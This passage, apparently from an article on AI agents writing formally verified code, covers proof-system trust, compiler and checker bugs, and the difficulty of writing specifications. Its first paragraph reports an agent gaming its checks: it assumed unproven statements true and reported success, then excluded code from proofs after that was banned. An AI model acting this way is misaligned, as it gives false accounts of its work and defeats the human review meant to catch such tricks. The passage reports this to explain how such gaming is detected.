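An agent can also exploit the proof system. When Philipp's agent couldn't prove some statements, it told the tool to assume they were true and reported success. Human review caught this and Philipp banned it, but the agent then excluded parts of the code from the proof. An automatic rule couldn't simply forbid that, because some code is legitimately left out of proofs. Ye and colleagues prevented agents from editing the specifications and screened their work for similar tricks. The screening rejected the best agent's proof as cheating for 14% of the specifications that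 the agent failed to complete.

Proved code can still go wrong if the compiler, the model of the processor or the proof checker is faulty. Philipp's proofs are about source code, which an unverified compiler turns into the program that runs. Ken Thompson's altered compiler could add a secret password to a login program even if its source code had been proved correct. Anthropic's proofs avoid this problem because they are about the compiled code, but they still rely on the model of the processor. Proof checkers can also have bugs. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions one in Lean, a leading checker, and recommends further tests before relying on proof code that an AI has written.

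Deciding what to prove is the hardest part to automate. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) argues that as agents get better at code and proofs, the difficulty shifts to turning an informal request into the right specification. In its 581 tasks, models write specifications for programming problems, and it checks them against inputs that people designed to break faulty solutions. These checks can reveal a bad specification only if someone has already worked out what the program should do.

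Ye and colleagues reviewed all their specifications by hand, but agents later proved that some were impossible to satisfy or conflicted with the reference code. A failed proof exposes these errors, but a specification that is merely too weak causes no failure, and the loop will accept any program that meets it.

In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) make the related point that a proof about a model applies to the software only if the model matches it. In the project they describe, Claude translated existing code into a formal model and found real bugs that led to 16 proposed fixes. Tolmach and Klaus work for a company that sells verification, but Philipp's experience supports their point. Philipp's supervisor wrote none of the code or proofs but still had to compare the agent's specifications with the published standards.
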